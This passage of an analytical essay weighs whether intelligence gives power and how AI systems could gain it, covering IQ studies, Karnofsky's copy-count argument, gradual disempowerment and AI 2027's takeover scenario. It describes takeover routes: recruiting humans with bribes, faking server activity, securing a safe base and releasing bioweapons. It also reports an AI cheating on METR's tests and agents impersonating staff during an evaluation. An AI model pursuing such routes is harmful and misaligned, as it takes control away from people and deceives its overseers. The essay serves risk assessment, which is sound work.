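That figure comes from the economist Jay Zagorsky, who compared the aptitude scores of 7,403 Americans with their answers to a 2004 survey about money. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that each additional IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year. Multiplying by 30 points gives Grace's range. The abstract of the published paper, *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007), gives the lower figure as $234, which would raise the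 bottom of the range to about $7,000. Zagorsky found no strong link between intelligence and total wealth.

Zagorsky held several other factors constant, which can hide part of the effect. If a high score gets someone into a good university and the degree leads to a good salary, comparing people with equal schooling leaves out this benefit of intelligence. Income is also a poor measure of power. Zagorsky jokes that university car parks contain few Rolls-Royces, but many professors could have earned more elsewhere and preferred to do research.

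Politicians are a better test, because holding office is a form of power. Grace says that elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses unusually good data, because the Swedish army tested nearly every man at 18 or 19. Mayors had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 points on the usual IQ scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical member of parliament outscored about 80% of men, which is more than a slight difference.

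Elected politicians also outscored their own siblings, by 70% as much as they outscored the population, so family privilege does not explain most of their advantage. But doctors had the highest scores of the professions compared, followed by academic economists and political scientists. The academics scored among the lowest for leadership, which army psychologists had judged from an interview.

Company bosses show a similar pattern. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same kind of army data on 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, height and the personality traits that army psychologists had rated. For each head of a large company, more than a hundred managers had a better combination than the median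 head but did not get such a job during the seven years of the study.

In one study, personality best predicted who became a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. This counts against Patel's suggestion that extreme power may be even less closely related to abstract reasoning than to height. He may still be right about presidents and dictators, who are too few for a study like this.

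A modest link between intelligence and success would explain why the people at the top are clever but rarely brilliant. A psychology textbook from Macmillan reports that intelligence and income had a correlation of 0.30 in Zagorsky's data, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, someone's expected distance from the average in intelligence is 0.30 times their distance from the average in income, measured in standard deviations. The median head of a large Swedish company is in the top 0.1% for income, about 3.1 standard deviations above average, so their expected intelligence is 0.30 × 3.1 = 0.93 standard deviations above average, or about the top 18%. The actual figure was 17%. The match is partly luck, since the correlation comes from American data and the executives are Swedish. But when success depends on many traits, the winners tend to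 be good at most of them without being the best at any.

Studies disagree about whether intelligence keeps rising with income among the very highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found that average cognitive ability in Sweden stops rising above about €60,000 a year, and that the top 1% score slightly lower than those just below them. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), found that the relationship is steepest at the top in Finland and Norway. They found some clever men with very low earnings but almost no top earners with the lowest scores. A reader of Patel's essay similarly asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Among humans, some minimum level of intelligence seems nearly necessary for reaching the top, but it is not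 enough to get most people there.

Evidence from humans may understate how much intelligence could help a misaligned AI gain power. Many intelligent people don't want power, and those who do compete with others who are about as intelligent. Neither limit need apply to an AI, which could want control and be far more intelligent than any human rival. Still, the human data show that luck, position and abilities that tests measure poorly strongly influence who gets power.

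### Clever people and clever countries

Intelligence seems to matter much more for countries than for individuals, which the economist Garett Jones calls the paradox of IQ. In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), he reports that an extra 15 IQ points is associated with about 15% higher wages for individuals within a country, while a national average IQ 15 points higher is associated with about 150% higher productivity.

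Jones thinks that much of the benefit of being clever goes to other people. People with higher test scores tend to save more, which pays for machines and buildings, and are more likely to support policies that he considers good for growth. They cooperate more in experiments where the same players meet repeatedly. They also make it possible to run production processes that a single mistake can ruin. If a product takes 100 steps and any error spoils it, workers who get each step right 99% of the time will produce a working product 37% of the time. Workers who get each step right 97% of the time will do so only 5% of the time.

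In *Hive Mind*, Jones also describes two negotiation experiments at Vanderbilt University. When students haggled over the price of tin, those with higher scores on a business-school entrance test did no better than the others. When they negotiated a complicated lease for a shop in a mall, pairs with higher average scores found more ways to make the deal valuable to both sides. In these experiments, intelligence helped people create value together but not take more from each other. Business students are fairly similar in ability, though, so the results may not hold for much larger differences.

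The comparison between countries has serious weaknesses. Richer countries can afford better food and health care, which raise test scores, so part of the link must come from wealth raising intelligence. Jones cites a study in the Indian city of Pune in which ten weeks of zinc supplements increased the number of correct answers on an IQ test by 15–25%. The economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko found a similar link between school test scores and economic growth, but warned that simple comparisons between countries seem to exaggerate how much the scores cause growth. Jones's national IQ figures also come from a small group of researchers around the psychologist Richard Lynn, who for some countries had to rely on whatever classrooms someone had happened to test.

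The true difference is therefore probably smaller than tenfold, but intelligence plausibly does more for a group than for any one member. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and they helped it build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat everyone else the way companies ordinarily beat competitors, and does not expect a single AI to outthink the world.

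One of his readers replies that this should not reassure anyone, because a single AI can copy itself and share memories between the copies, which already makes it a collective. Trevithick did not benefit much from Britain's empire, but copies with a common goal might not care which of them benefited.

### Whether people are too alike for the comparison

Defenders of premise 2 often say that differences in intelligence among people are tiny compared with the difference between people and a superintelligence. A reply to the forum post *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* compares a superintelligence to Einstein learning chess by playing against five-year-olds. He might lose the first few games, but he would soon start winning. On this view, money and connections decide contests between people because the contestants are almost equally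 intelligent.

Grace doubts that people are so alike, and also uses chess as evidence. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By the Elo formula, the weaker of two players that far apart would score about one point in 100,000 games on average. Computers also reached amateur level in the 1950s but took about four decades to reach world-champion level, in 1997. If everyone played almost equally well, computers should have passed all of us quickly.

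The chess example shows that people differ enormously in some skills, but much of that difference comes from practice, and chess programs have gone well beyond the human champions since 1997. Even large differences between people can be small compared with what is possible. The evidence from mayors and executives covers differences of perhaps 30 IQ points, so it would be rash to use it to predict either a large or a small effect from a difference many times larger.

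### Social skill and superpowers

A more direct reply to Patel is that an AI need not resemble a physicist. Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* against imagining a very intelligent machine as a very intelligent nerd, brilliant at science and hopeless with people. He lists six abilities that would each give an AI great strategic power, and calls them cognitive *superpowers*:

- *Intelligence amplification* is improving its own intelligence.
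- *Strategizing* is making long-term plans and overcoming intelligent opposition.
- *Social manipulation* is persuading people and understanding how to influence them.
- *Hacking* is finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.
- *Technology research* is designing new technology, including weapons.
- *Economic productivity* is doing work that earns money.

Bostrom's list includes persuasion and strategy, so he is not assuming that skill at science is enough. He also thinks an AI could use one superpower to get others. A system good enough at AI research could redesign itself to be more persuasive, and one good enough at hacking could steal the computing power it needed for that research.

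The list is useful because it splits a vague claim about intelligence into six claims that people can check separately. Today's training suits some of the six abilities better than others. Companies train AI heavily on software and research, which are close to hacking, technology research and intelligence amplification. Strategy against human opponents is harder to train because campaigns take years and nobody can replay them thousands of times. Persuasion is somewhere in between, because a company can measure whether a customer bought something after a conversation but needs longer to find out whether people would trust an AI with an army.

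A reader who replied to Patel's essay on another forum argues that a single system could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. In human politics these skills usually belong to different people, who have to find and trust one another. According to this reader, powerful leaders often have little idea what science would let them do with their authority. An AI with both skills would not have that problem. Nothing known about AI rules out such a system, but the ability to prove theorems is not evidence of a feel for people.

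People can also resist social skill. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems own nothing, cannot vote and speak so movingly that people are constantly tempted to give them power. People refuse mainly because everyone knows what the systems want. An excellent persuader with a terrible reputation may get less done than a mediocre one whom people trust.

### The case that people would lose

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. They describe intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. They also argue that one can know who will win without knowing how, just as a person playing a top chess program can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves. They imagine Aztec soldiers watching the first Spanish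 ships arrive, unable to guess that the strangers had sticks that killed from a distance. A superintelligence might surprise us just as badly.

The word "steering" comes close to making the argument circular, since a system that is good at steering the world is powerful by definition. But Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to expect AI to acquire this skill. A system that learns to succeed at long, difficult tasks has to learn to get around obstacles, and this may carry over to obstacles that people put in its way. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, which fits the argument, but the behavior of the research agents that abandoned their best ideas within ten hours does not fit it well.

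The chess comparison assumes that both sides begin with the same pieces. Skill can make up for a handicap, and a top program can beat many amateurs after giving up its queen, but no program can checkmate anyone with only a king. Grace makes the same point about power in general. She knows of no reason to think that a party with more intelligence would always win in the end against one with more of everything else. The outcome depends on how large each advantage is.

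Many conflicts also differ from chess because both sides can lose. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve, however clever they are. A less intelligent party can win such a contest by making its threat believable.

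The Aztec example fits the cultural account of power better than it fits premise 2. The Spaniards were not a more intelligent species, but they had inherited guns, steel and ships from a larger network of societies, carried smallpox, and fought alongside many thousands of local allies who wanted to end Aztec rule. An AI in their position would have to use its intelligence to gain either technology that people lacked or allies among its opponents.

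### Which version of the premise survives

Intelligence helps a party gain power when other things are equal, but the more intelligent party does not always end up with more power. This advantage alone does not show that AI would cause a catastrophe, because other things would not be equal. People start with the factories, the armies and the legal right to switch the machines off.

A more limited version of the claim is much harder to dismiss. A large group of AI systems would probably be more powerful than people if the systems were well ahead of people in the whole range of relevant skills, including social ones, could coordinate well, and had access to society's knowledge and tools. This version relies on the same things that made humans powerful, so it does not need the chimpanzee analogy. It may not hold if any of the three conditions is unmet, and test scores in mathematics and coding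 support only part of the first.

How much more skilled a competitor must be to win depends on the kind of contest. *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* suggests that important decisions often depend on information nobody has, so a superintelligence might choose a plan with a 48% chance of success where a person would choose one with a 45% chance. In a single attempt to seize control, three percentage points would hardly matter. But if two competitors each made 1,000 decisions with those odds, the better one would have more successes about nine times in ten. A small advantage in judgement is therefore much more dangerous in a long economic competition than in a sudden coup, at least while the decisions are independent and no single failure is fatal.

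Large companies already have some of these advantages over individuals. Grace points out that they pursue goals, seek power and do things no single person could, and that the standard argument about AI would seem to imply that companies will take over the world. They cause real problems, but people have mostly kept them under control. One reason is that companies consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign. The automated firms Patel expects would have far fewer employees who could do these things.

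## How AI systems could gain power through numbers, work and delegation

Humans became powerful mainly by working together in large groups, and AI systems might do the same even if no single system could outthink everyone. They could outnumber people, or do so much of society's work that people could no longer manage without them. That dependence could develop without a fight, and without any AI wanting power. In 2026, though, AI systems own nothing, have no legal standing and run on machines that people build and can switch off.

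### The argument from numbers

The best-known version of the argument comes from Holden Karnofsky's blog, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He sets superintelligence aside and supposes that an AI system can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. The company that trains the first one could therefore use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies:

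copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 per second, or about 3.15 × 10^21 a year. The number of operations used for training could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

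Karnofsky's inputs are illustrative values based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, chosen for a world in which such AI arrives around 2036. The report's central estimate is that a copy would need ten times as much computing. If nothing else changed, that would make the answer 32 million. The formula also ignores how long training takes. A company that finished training in four months would own enough hardware to run three times as many copies as the formula gives.

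### How many agents the hardware could run

Newer estimates start from the supply of chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, began with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because this memory limits how many AI chips anyone can make. They concluded that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models could run at once. An agent that never stops works about 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so 33 million agents would work as many hours as about 145 million full-time employees.

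These numbers are not far below Karnofsky's, but his are based on the computing for one training run. These are based on the whole industry's chips, so rival companies would split the 33 to 171 million among themselves.

The capacity to run agents is also growing quickly. It grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Three more years at that pace would multiply it about a hundredfold. In one of Grace's scenarios, AI does a tiny fraction of the world's thinking at first and most of it only several decades later, so people gain long experience of dealing with its attempts to grab power. Growth this fast would leave them much less time to gain that experience.

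The number of workers these agents amount to is far less certain. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. OpenAI's models were producing perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output equals that of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of METR's programming tasks, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Comparing OpenAI's computing power with that of the human brain gives about 100,000.

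All these calculations apply only to tasks that AI can do. If 100 million agents all fail at the same step of a job, they cannot finish it, even if they outnumber the people who can.

Speed can make a smaller population of AI systems more formidable. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of an AI system at 50 times human speed. Together they would do as many hours of thinking as 50 million people, but unlike a person, each copy could finish a year of consecutive thinking in about a week.

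### From a large population to a safe base

Because people could still unplug the servers, Karnofsky thinks a hostile population of AI systems would need at least one "headquarters" where it could run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting it down. He suggests several ways to get one. The systems might use bribes, threats or promises of good treatment later to recruit people to rent land and servers in their own names. They might fake their activity on a company's servers so that they appeared to be earning the company money. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

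Until then, Karnofsky expects them mostly to behave well, just as rebels hold back when an isolated uprising would fail. Companies would see scattered theft or lying but keep expanding their use of AI because it was profitable. Restricting AI to a small share of the world's computers might not help either. A single escaped system could rent or hack more servers and copy itself, with little competition for them.

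Karnofsky calls this part speculative, and it is much weaker than the arithmetic. He assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it. Large populations have often obeyed small governments because nobody could organise a revolt without being caught. Copies of one model might organise more easily than people, since each copy could guess that the others would react to an opportunity as it would. But for the same reason, people who caught one copy plotting would learn a lot about all the others. Different models would have less of both this advantage and this weakness.

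### How competition could hand decisions to AI

Gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to plot or to have a safe base. Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with why institutions serve people. People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need them. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them healthy and willing to cooperate.

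AI then becomes better or cheaper at more and more of this work. Suppose a freight company has a manager approve every price, while its rival lets AI agents quote prices within a second. The first company loses customers until it copies the second, even though neither wants AI to run the freight business. A company could keep its manager if all its rivals kept theirs, but each rival would then gain by switching to agents.

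Once institutions no longer need people's work, they have less reason to look after them. Something like this already happens in some countries where the government is funded largely by oil revenue. It depends less on taxes, so it has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Losses in one area then make losses in others harder to resist. People with less money have less political influence. Voters who get their news and entertainment from AI may come to want different things, and officials who rely on AI to draft laws may struggle to restrain companies that AI runs. Culture could also change because, once machines do the work, ideas that leave people unable to work or feed themselves can spread without weakening the economy. In the past, a society with such ideas would not last long. Eventually, people can no longer reverse the process.

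The pressure to delegate may be strongest in the military, where falling behind can mean defeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI, and that operations will then become too complex for people to oversee. As one remedy, it considers having each country insist that its adversaries keep people in control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that several governments have given such assurances about nuclear launches, but doubts that every nuclear power would keep them. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state that is losing ground might find automation attractive.

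### Whether ownership and resistance would protect people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, agrees that people would stop earning wages but denies that they would all lose economic power. People would still own the factories, chips and shares. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to these owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could start another copy whenever wages rose above the cost of running one, so competition would keep wages close to that cost. Governments could also tax AI earnings heavily and give the money to people.

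On this view, the likelier danger is that a few people end up with nearly everything. Families that live on wages would lose their income, while those that live on shares would grow richer. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite our solving the technical problem of AI alignment is about one-tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Only a few dozen people control the leading companies and governments, and they could probably agree to stop if truthful AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose everything.

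The objection is weaker if premise 3 is true and some of the most capable systems work against people. The author accepts this, because people would then lack truthful advisers. For example, a landlady may own a building while her agent chooses the tenants, collects the rent and writes the accounts. If the accounts are false, she won't know what the agent is doing with her building. Competition gives owners no reason to transfer their property to AI, but it encourages them to stop checking what AI does with it.

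The notes also suggest that mild misalignment might not last. Millions of AI systems, thinking over 100 times as fast as people, would have years to work on fixing it while people slowly lost influence. They might succeed, or they might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would bring the danger closer to a takeover. But the notes also describe how mild misalignment could persist. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks, companies would sell it to them, and the people who insisted on truthful AI would control a shrinking share of the economy.

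The philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios on different grounds. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as each change reinforces the next. He finds this implausible because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them might organise against it years before it could.

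This makes a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people would keep control. Jedlička himself expects that anticipation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict. A government that feared strikes or unrest might automate its police and offices sooner. Resistance in one country also wouldn't solve the freight company's problem if competitors abroad kept automating.

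Sienicki and Sienicki consider delegation reversible while people keep effective rights to decide, can replace the systems they rely on and have institutions able to change the arrangement. Most delegation in 2026 probably meets these conditions, since even the AI companies still employ people who could do much of the work they give to agents. The conditions will be harder to meet once the people who know how to do the work have retired and nobody has trained replacements.

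### What AI systems still lack

The most obvious obstacle to AI systems gaining power is that they have no money. Grace expects people to own them and keep what they earn, and sees no need to pay a system that already does the work it was built for. If so, an AI that invents a valuable drug makes its owner richer but gets no money itself. It might still gain some influence through its work, for example by writing advertisements that sell the product and also slightly favour its own goals.

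A law allowing AI systems to own property would remove this obstacle, but a willing person could help them get around it much sooner. Karnofsky notes that an AI could sign agreements digitally and send money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency, or have a human ally make the purchase. Agents that manage someone else's budget already influence how the money is spent, which is part of what ownership would give them, but they have no right to keep the money if the owner objects.

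Legal standing also matters, because an AI that the law treats as property cannot found a company or sue anyone. Several scholars want to change this. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a legal entity with a human owner and its own assets, through which AI agents would act. They answer the worry about human disempowerment by arguing that AI will become a large part of the economy anyway, and that people will keep the power to vote and regulate. This assumes that people can keep political power after losing economic power, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) goes further and argues that ownership stops making sense once a system pursues its own goals, changes itself and reasons about its position in institutions. These are still proposals. Legal standing may also have benefits, because AI systems with rights might be easier to bargain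 with.

Employers also have reason to avoid agents they cannot trust, as Grace argued. A reliable test of an AI's goals would let employers trust the systems that deserved it, but a long record of good behaviour might lead them to trust some that did not. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, agents taking part in another company's safety evaluation tried to exploit Epoch's website and impersonated staff. Incidents like this have not stopped companies from using more agents. Employers do not need to trust an AI much when a computer can check its results, as in a lot of programming. Distrust therefore limits delegation most where people cannot check the work, such as in military command.

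The physical obstacle seems the hardest to remove. Epoch AI explains that AI chips require processors from the most advanced factories, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and specialised packaging to join them. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of the memory and the packaging. AI systems that defeated people without taking over this work would gradually run out of working hardware. They would also need power stations, cooling and someone to replace broken parts. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make a similar point about economic growth, that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

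In 2026 the supply chain still relies on people. Robots and automated factories could end this dependence, and Karnofsky suggests that people might unwittingly help build robots with hidden back doors. The shortage of memory also limits how many agents anyone can run, but software can ease it. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so the same budget buys far more work even when chips are scarce.

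This dependence is also why a powerful AI might keep trading with people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that an AI's gains from trade with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. For example, an AI with robots that run a chip factory as well as people do would lose nothing if the people stopped work. Some people hope that an AI in a vastly richer economy would leave people alone because they would cost little to support. According to the paper, this works only if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. If the AI and people want the same land and energy, the AI may be able to outbid them.

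People's bargaining power also depends on whether they could cope if they stopped cooperating with AI systems. A threat to shut down the data centres is believable while hospitals, banks and power grids can manage without them for a while. Each time a service drops its manual backup, the threat becomes less believable, even if AI systems still depend on people just as much.

### Whether the same argument would condemn companies

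Grace compares AI systems with companies by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the case for catastrophe. Pursuing goals is useful in a company. A goal such as maximising revenue can serve people for a time and later conflict with their interests, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals society would want it to have. The altered argument leads to the same catastrophic conclusion, but few people accept that conclusion about companies.

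She anticipates the replies that companies are made of people, or are not smart or coherent enough to take over. She argues that anyone who gives one of these replies has added a condition to the original argument, and must then show that AI meets it.

Companies are made of people, which restrains them in two ways. A company that plans to dump poisonous waste needs drivers, clerks and managers to help, or at least to keep quiet. If the plan needs 40 people and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 13%. If automation reduces the number to four, the chance rises to about 81%. The company must also keep its workers alive and fit to work, whether or not anyone in it has a conscience. The automated firms that Patel expects would lose both restraints, unless the agents that replaced the employees were also willing to refuse or report.

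AI may also remove the other two limits. Companies make decisions slowly, through meetings, and their departments often work against one another. Copies of one model could share information far faster and might have fewer conflicting interests. It is uncertain whether they would be more coherent, since copies with different jobs and instructions could also work against one another.

The history of companies is less reassuring than the objection suggests. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India. The people who made up the company profited from its rule, and most of those who suffered under it had no say in it. The British government was able to take over its territories in 1858 because the company still depended on Parliament for its legal powers and had no army that could defeat Britain's. A government that relied on automated firms for its weapons, revenue and advice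 would find it much harder to take power away from them.

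## Whether several rival AI systems would leave people with bargaining power

Premise 4 is that no other party will be both strong enough and willing to stop the AI systems that work against people. It is easiest to defend if one company's AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined. If several rivals share power, people could be weaker than each of them and still influence the outcome, because a rival might need their help to win.

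### What would give one AI a decisive lead

Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. According to the forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Even a monopoly on a powerful weapon may not be enough. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had just a handful at first, and Soviet spies helped end the monopoly.

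A decisive lead would most likely come from a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI systems of a fictional company, OpenBrain, eventually make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, while its Chinese rival is two months behind. At that speed, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace. The loop would slow as good ideas became harder to find, but the leader might already have won by then.

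Governments could also create a decisive lead by merging projects. In the same story, US officials draw up a plan to hand other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued by analogy with historical cases that even without a sudden explosion in capability, a slower acceleration could produce such a lead. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and offered an improved version.

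How long a lead has to be depends on how quickly each side can act. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model a leading AI that attacks as soon as it can and a second AI that tries to prepare a defence. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose one AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack. A second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, so it is ready on day 18 and the attack fails. If it were 60 days behind, the attack would succeed. In this simple model the leader has an advantage because the defender has to make up for its late start. How long the AI systems take to become dangerous makes no difference, provided it is the same for both.

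Close competition and the spread of technology narrow the gap between the leading AI company and its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a smaller gap when more companies compete, and a larger one when capability improves in unpredictable jumps. The top companies seemed close in late 2026, but they test and use new models before releasing them, so outsiders could miss a growing lead.

Technology can also spread without creating an independent rival. If a government steals a copy of a misaligned model, it gets the model's goals as well. Two countries would then have the model, but the copies might still work for the same side.

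### How the weakest party can hold the balance

People can be weaker than every rival group of AI systems and still have bargaining power. Suppose two rival AI groups have 5 and 4 votes, people have 2, and winning takes 6. No party can win alone, but any two can win together, so the strongest group needs a partner just as much as people do.

The *Shapley–Shubik index* expresses this as a number. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, a party's share of the bargaining power is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival gives the coalition enough strength to win. Three parties can join in six orders. Here the second to join always completes a winning coalition, and each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3.

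If people's strength falls to 1, they and the weaker AI group together have only 5, so every winning coalition must include the stronger group. People turn a losing coalition into a winning one only when they join second, right after the stronger group, which happens in one of the six possible orders. The same is true of the weaker AI group, even though it is four times as strong as people. If the strongest party has 7 and 7 is enough to win, it doesn't need anyone else's support.

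| Strengths | Needed to win | Shares of bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2 | 6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 6 | 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 7, 4, 2 | 7 | 1, 0, 0 |

The middle case has the same structure as a well-known example in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011), where three parties have 50, 49 and 1 votes and it takes 51 to win.

Real parliaments work like this too. Teaching notes from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, give the example of a Canadian parliament in which the Liberals had 109 seats, the Tories 107, the New Democrats 31 and others 17. Any two of the three largest parties had a majority, so the New Democrats had as much bargaining power as parties more than three times their size, and the 17 others had none. The New Democrats kept the Liberals in office for a while in return for policies they wanted. At the next election, in 1974, the Liberals won a majority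 and no longer needed them.

Bargaining power can disappear just as abruptly in a race between AI systems. Suppose the strongest group starts with a strength of 5 and grows by a fifth every month, while the other two parties stay at 4 and 2. After one month the strongest group has 6. The other two can now only match it by combining, and people's share of the bargaining power falls from 1/3 to 1/6. After two months it has 7.2 and can defeat both together. If all three parties grew at the same rate, the shares would never change.

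The example relies on three assumptions, and each could fail.

- *Strengths add up.* Human soldiers might add nothing to an AI's drones, or people might control something the AI cannot replace, such as a chip factory, and be worth far more than 2.
- *Agreements hold.* If people help the group with 4 to defeat the group with 5, they are left facing a partner twice as strong as they are.
- *People remain a separate party.* If people's weapons and power stations run on the strongest group's software, that group may really have 7 of the 11 points, and it does not need anyone's consent.

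The index also treats every order of joining as equally likely. If the two AI groups would rather deal with each other than with people, people's share is smaller than the table shows.

### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about what can happen when people have no such bargaining power. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a developing crisis. They intended the story as their best guess about the future and wrote two endings.

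In the ending where the race continues, OpenBrain's AI and its Chinese counterpart are both secretly misaligned. They agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, so people never gain bargaining power from the rivalry. People on both sides wrongly trust Consensus-1, and its robot factories spread across the world. In 2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, activates them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

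Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects to the last part. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027 but accepts the story's dates for the sake of argument. In the story, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, which he finds inconsistent with its claim that medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories, the second strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

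His case is most concrete in biology. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, telling people within hours that they are infected by a factor of 3, and boosting the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so the average would fall to about 0.8, and an outbreak would die out.

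The margin is thin, though. Buterin estimates a 10- to 20-fold reduction in spread, and after a tenfold reduction each measles case would still infect 1.5 people, enough for the disease to keep spreading. An engineered disease could be more contagious than measles. Buterin also says that his biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, but he doubts that either could produce the sudden, complete victory in the story.

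In computer security, attackers currently have an advantage because they need only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. The chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found is 1%. Even when each side has found 99, the attacker has almost certainly found the one the defender missed. But once the defender has found and fixed all 100, the attacker has none left to use. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein likewise think attack has the advantage when both sides invest little, and that heavy investment may favour defence.

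Buterin expects software to get to that point because developers will be able to run AI bug-finders before releasing a program, or prove mathematically that it has no flaws of a given kind. He accepts that some flaws will survive because people struggle to specify what they want, but thinks this matters less for a simple requirement such as keeping intruders out of a life-support system. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies could not write secure code for that, they would not be as powerful as the story assumes. The danger is greatest during the transition, when an attacker may have a much better bug-finder than the people maintaining old hospital and power-station software.

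To protect people from persuasion by AI, Buterin wants them to have AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from a slightly weaker AI analyst. He gives an early example, a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for dubious links and rumours. Equipping everyone in time would be very hard, so he suggests starting with politicians, officials and key company employees.

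These defences work only if local authorities control their own physical security, the leading AI cannot disable all their systems at once, and it cannot convince people that defending themselves is unnecessary. Even then, Buterin does not expect people to win outright. He argues that a good chance of an attack partly failing might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model partly supports this. In their model, the leader has little reason to hold back if it loses nothing from a failed attack, but it may hold back if failure would bring retaliation or the loss of valuable trade.

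### Whether anyone else could build the defences

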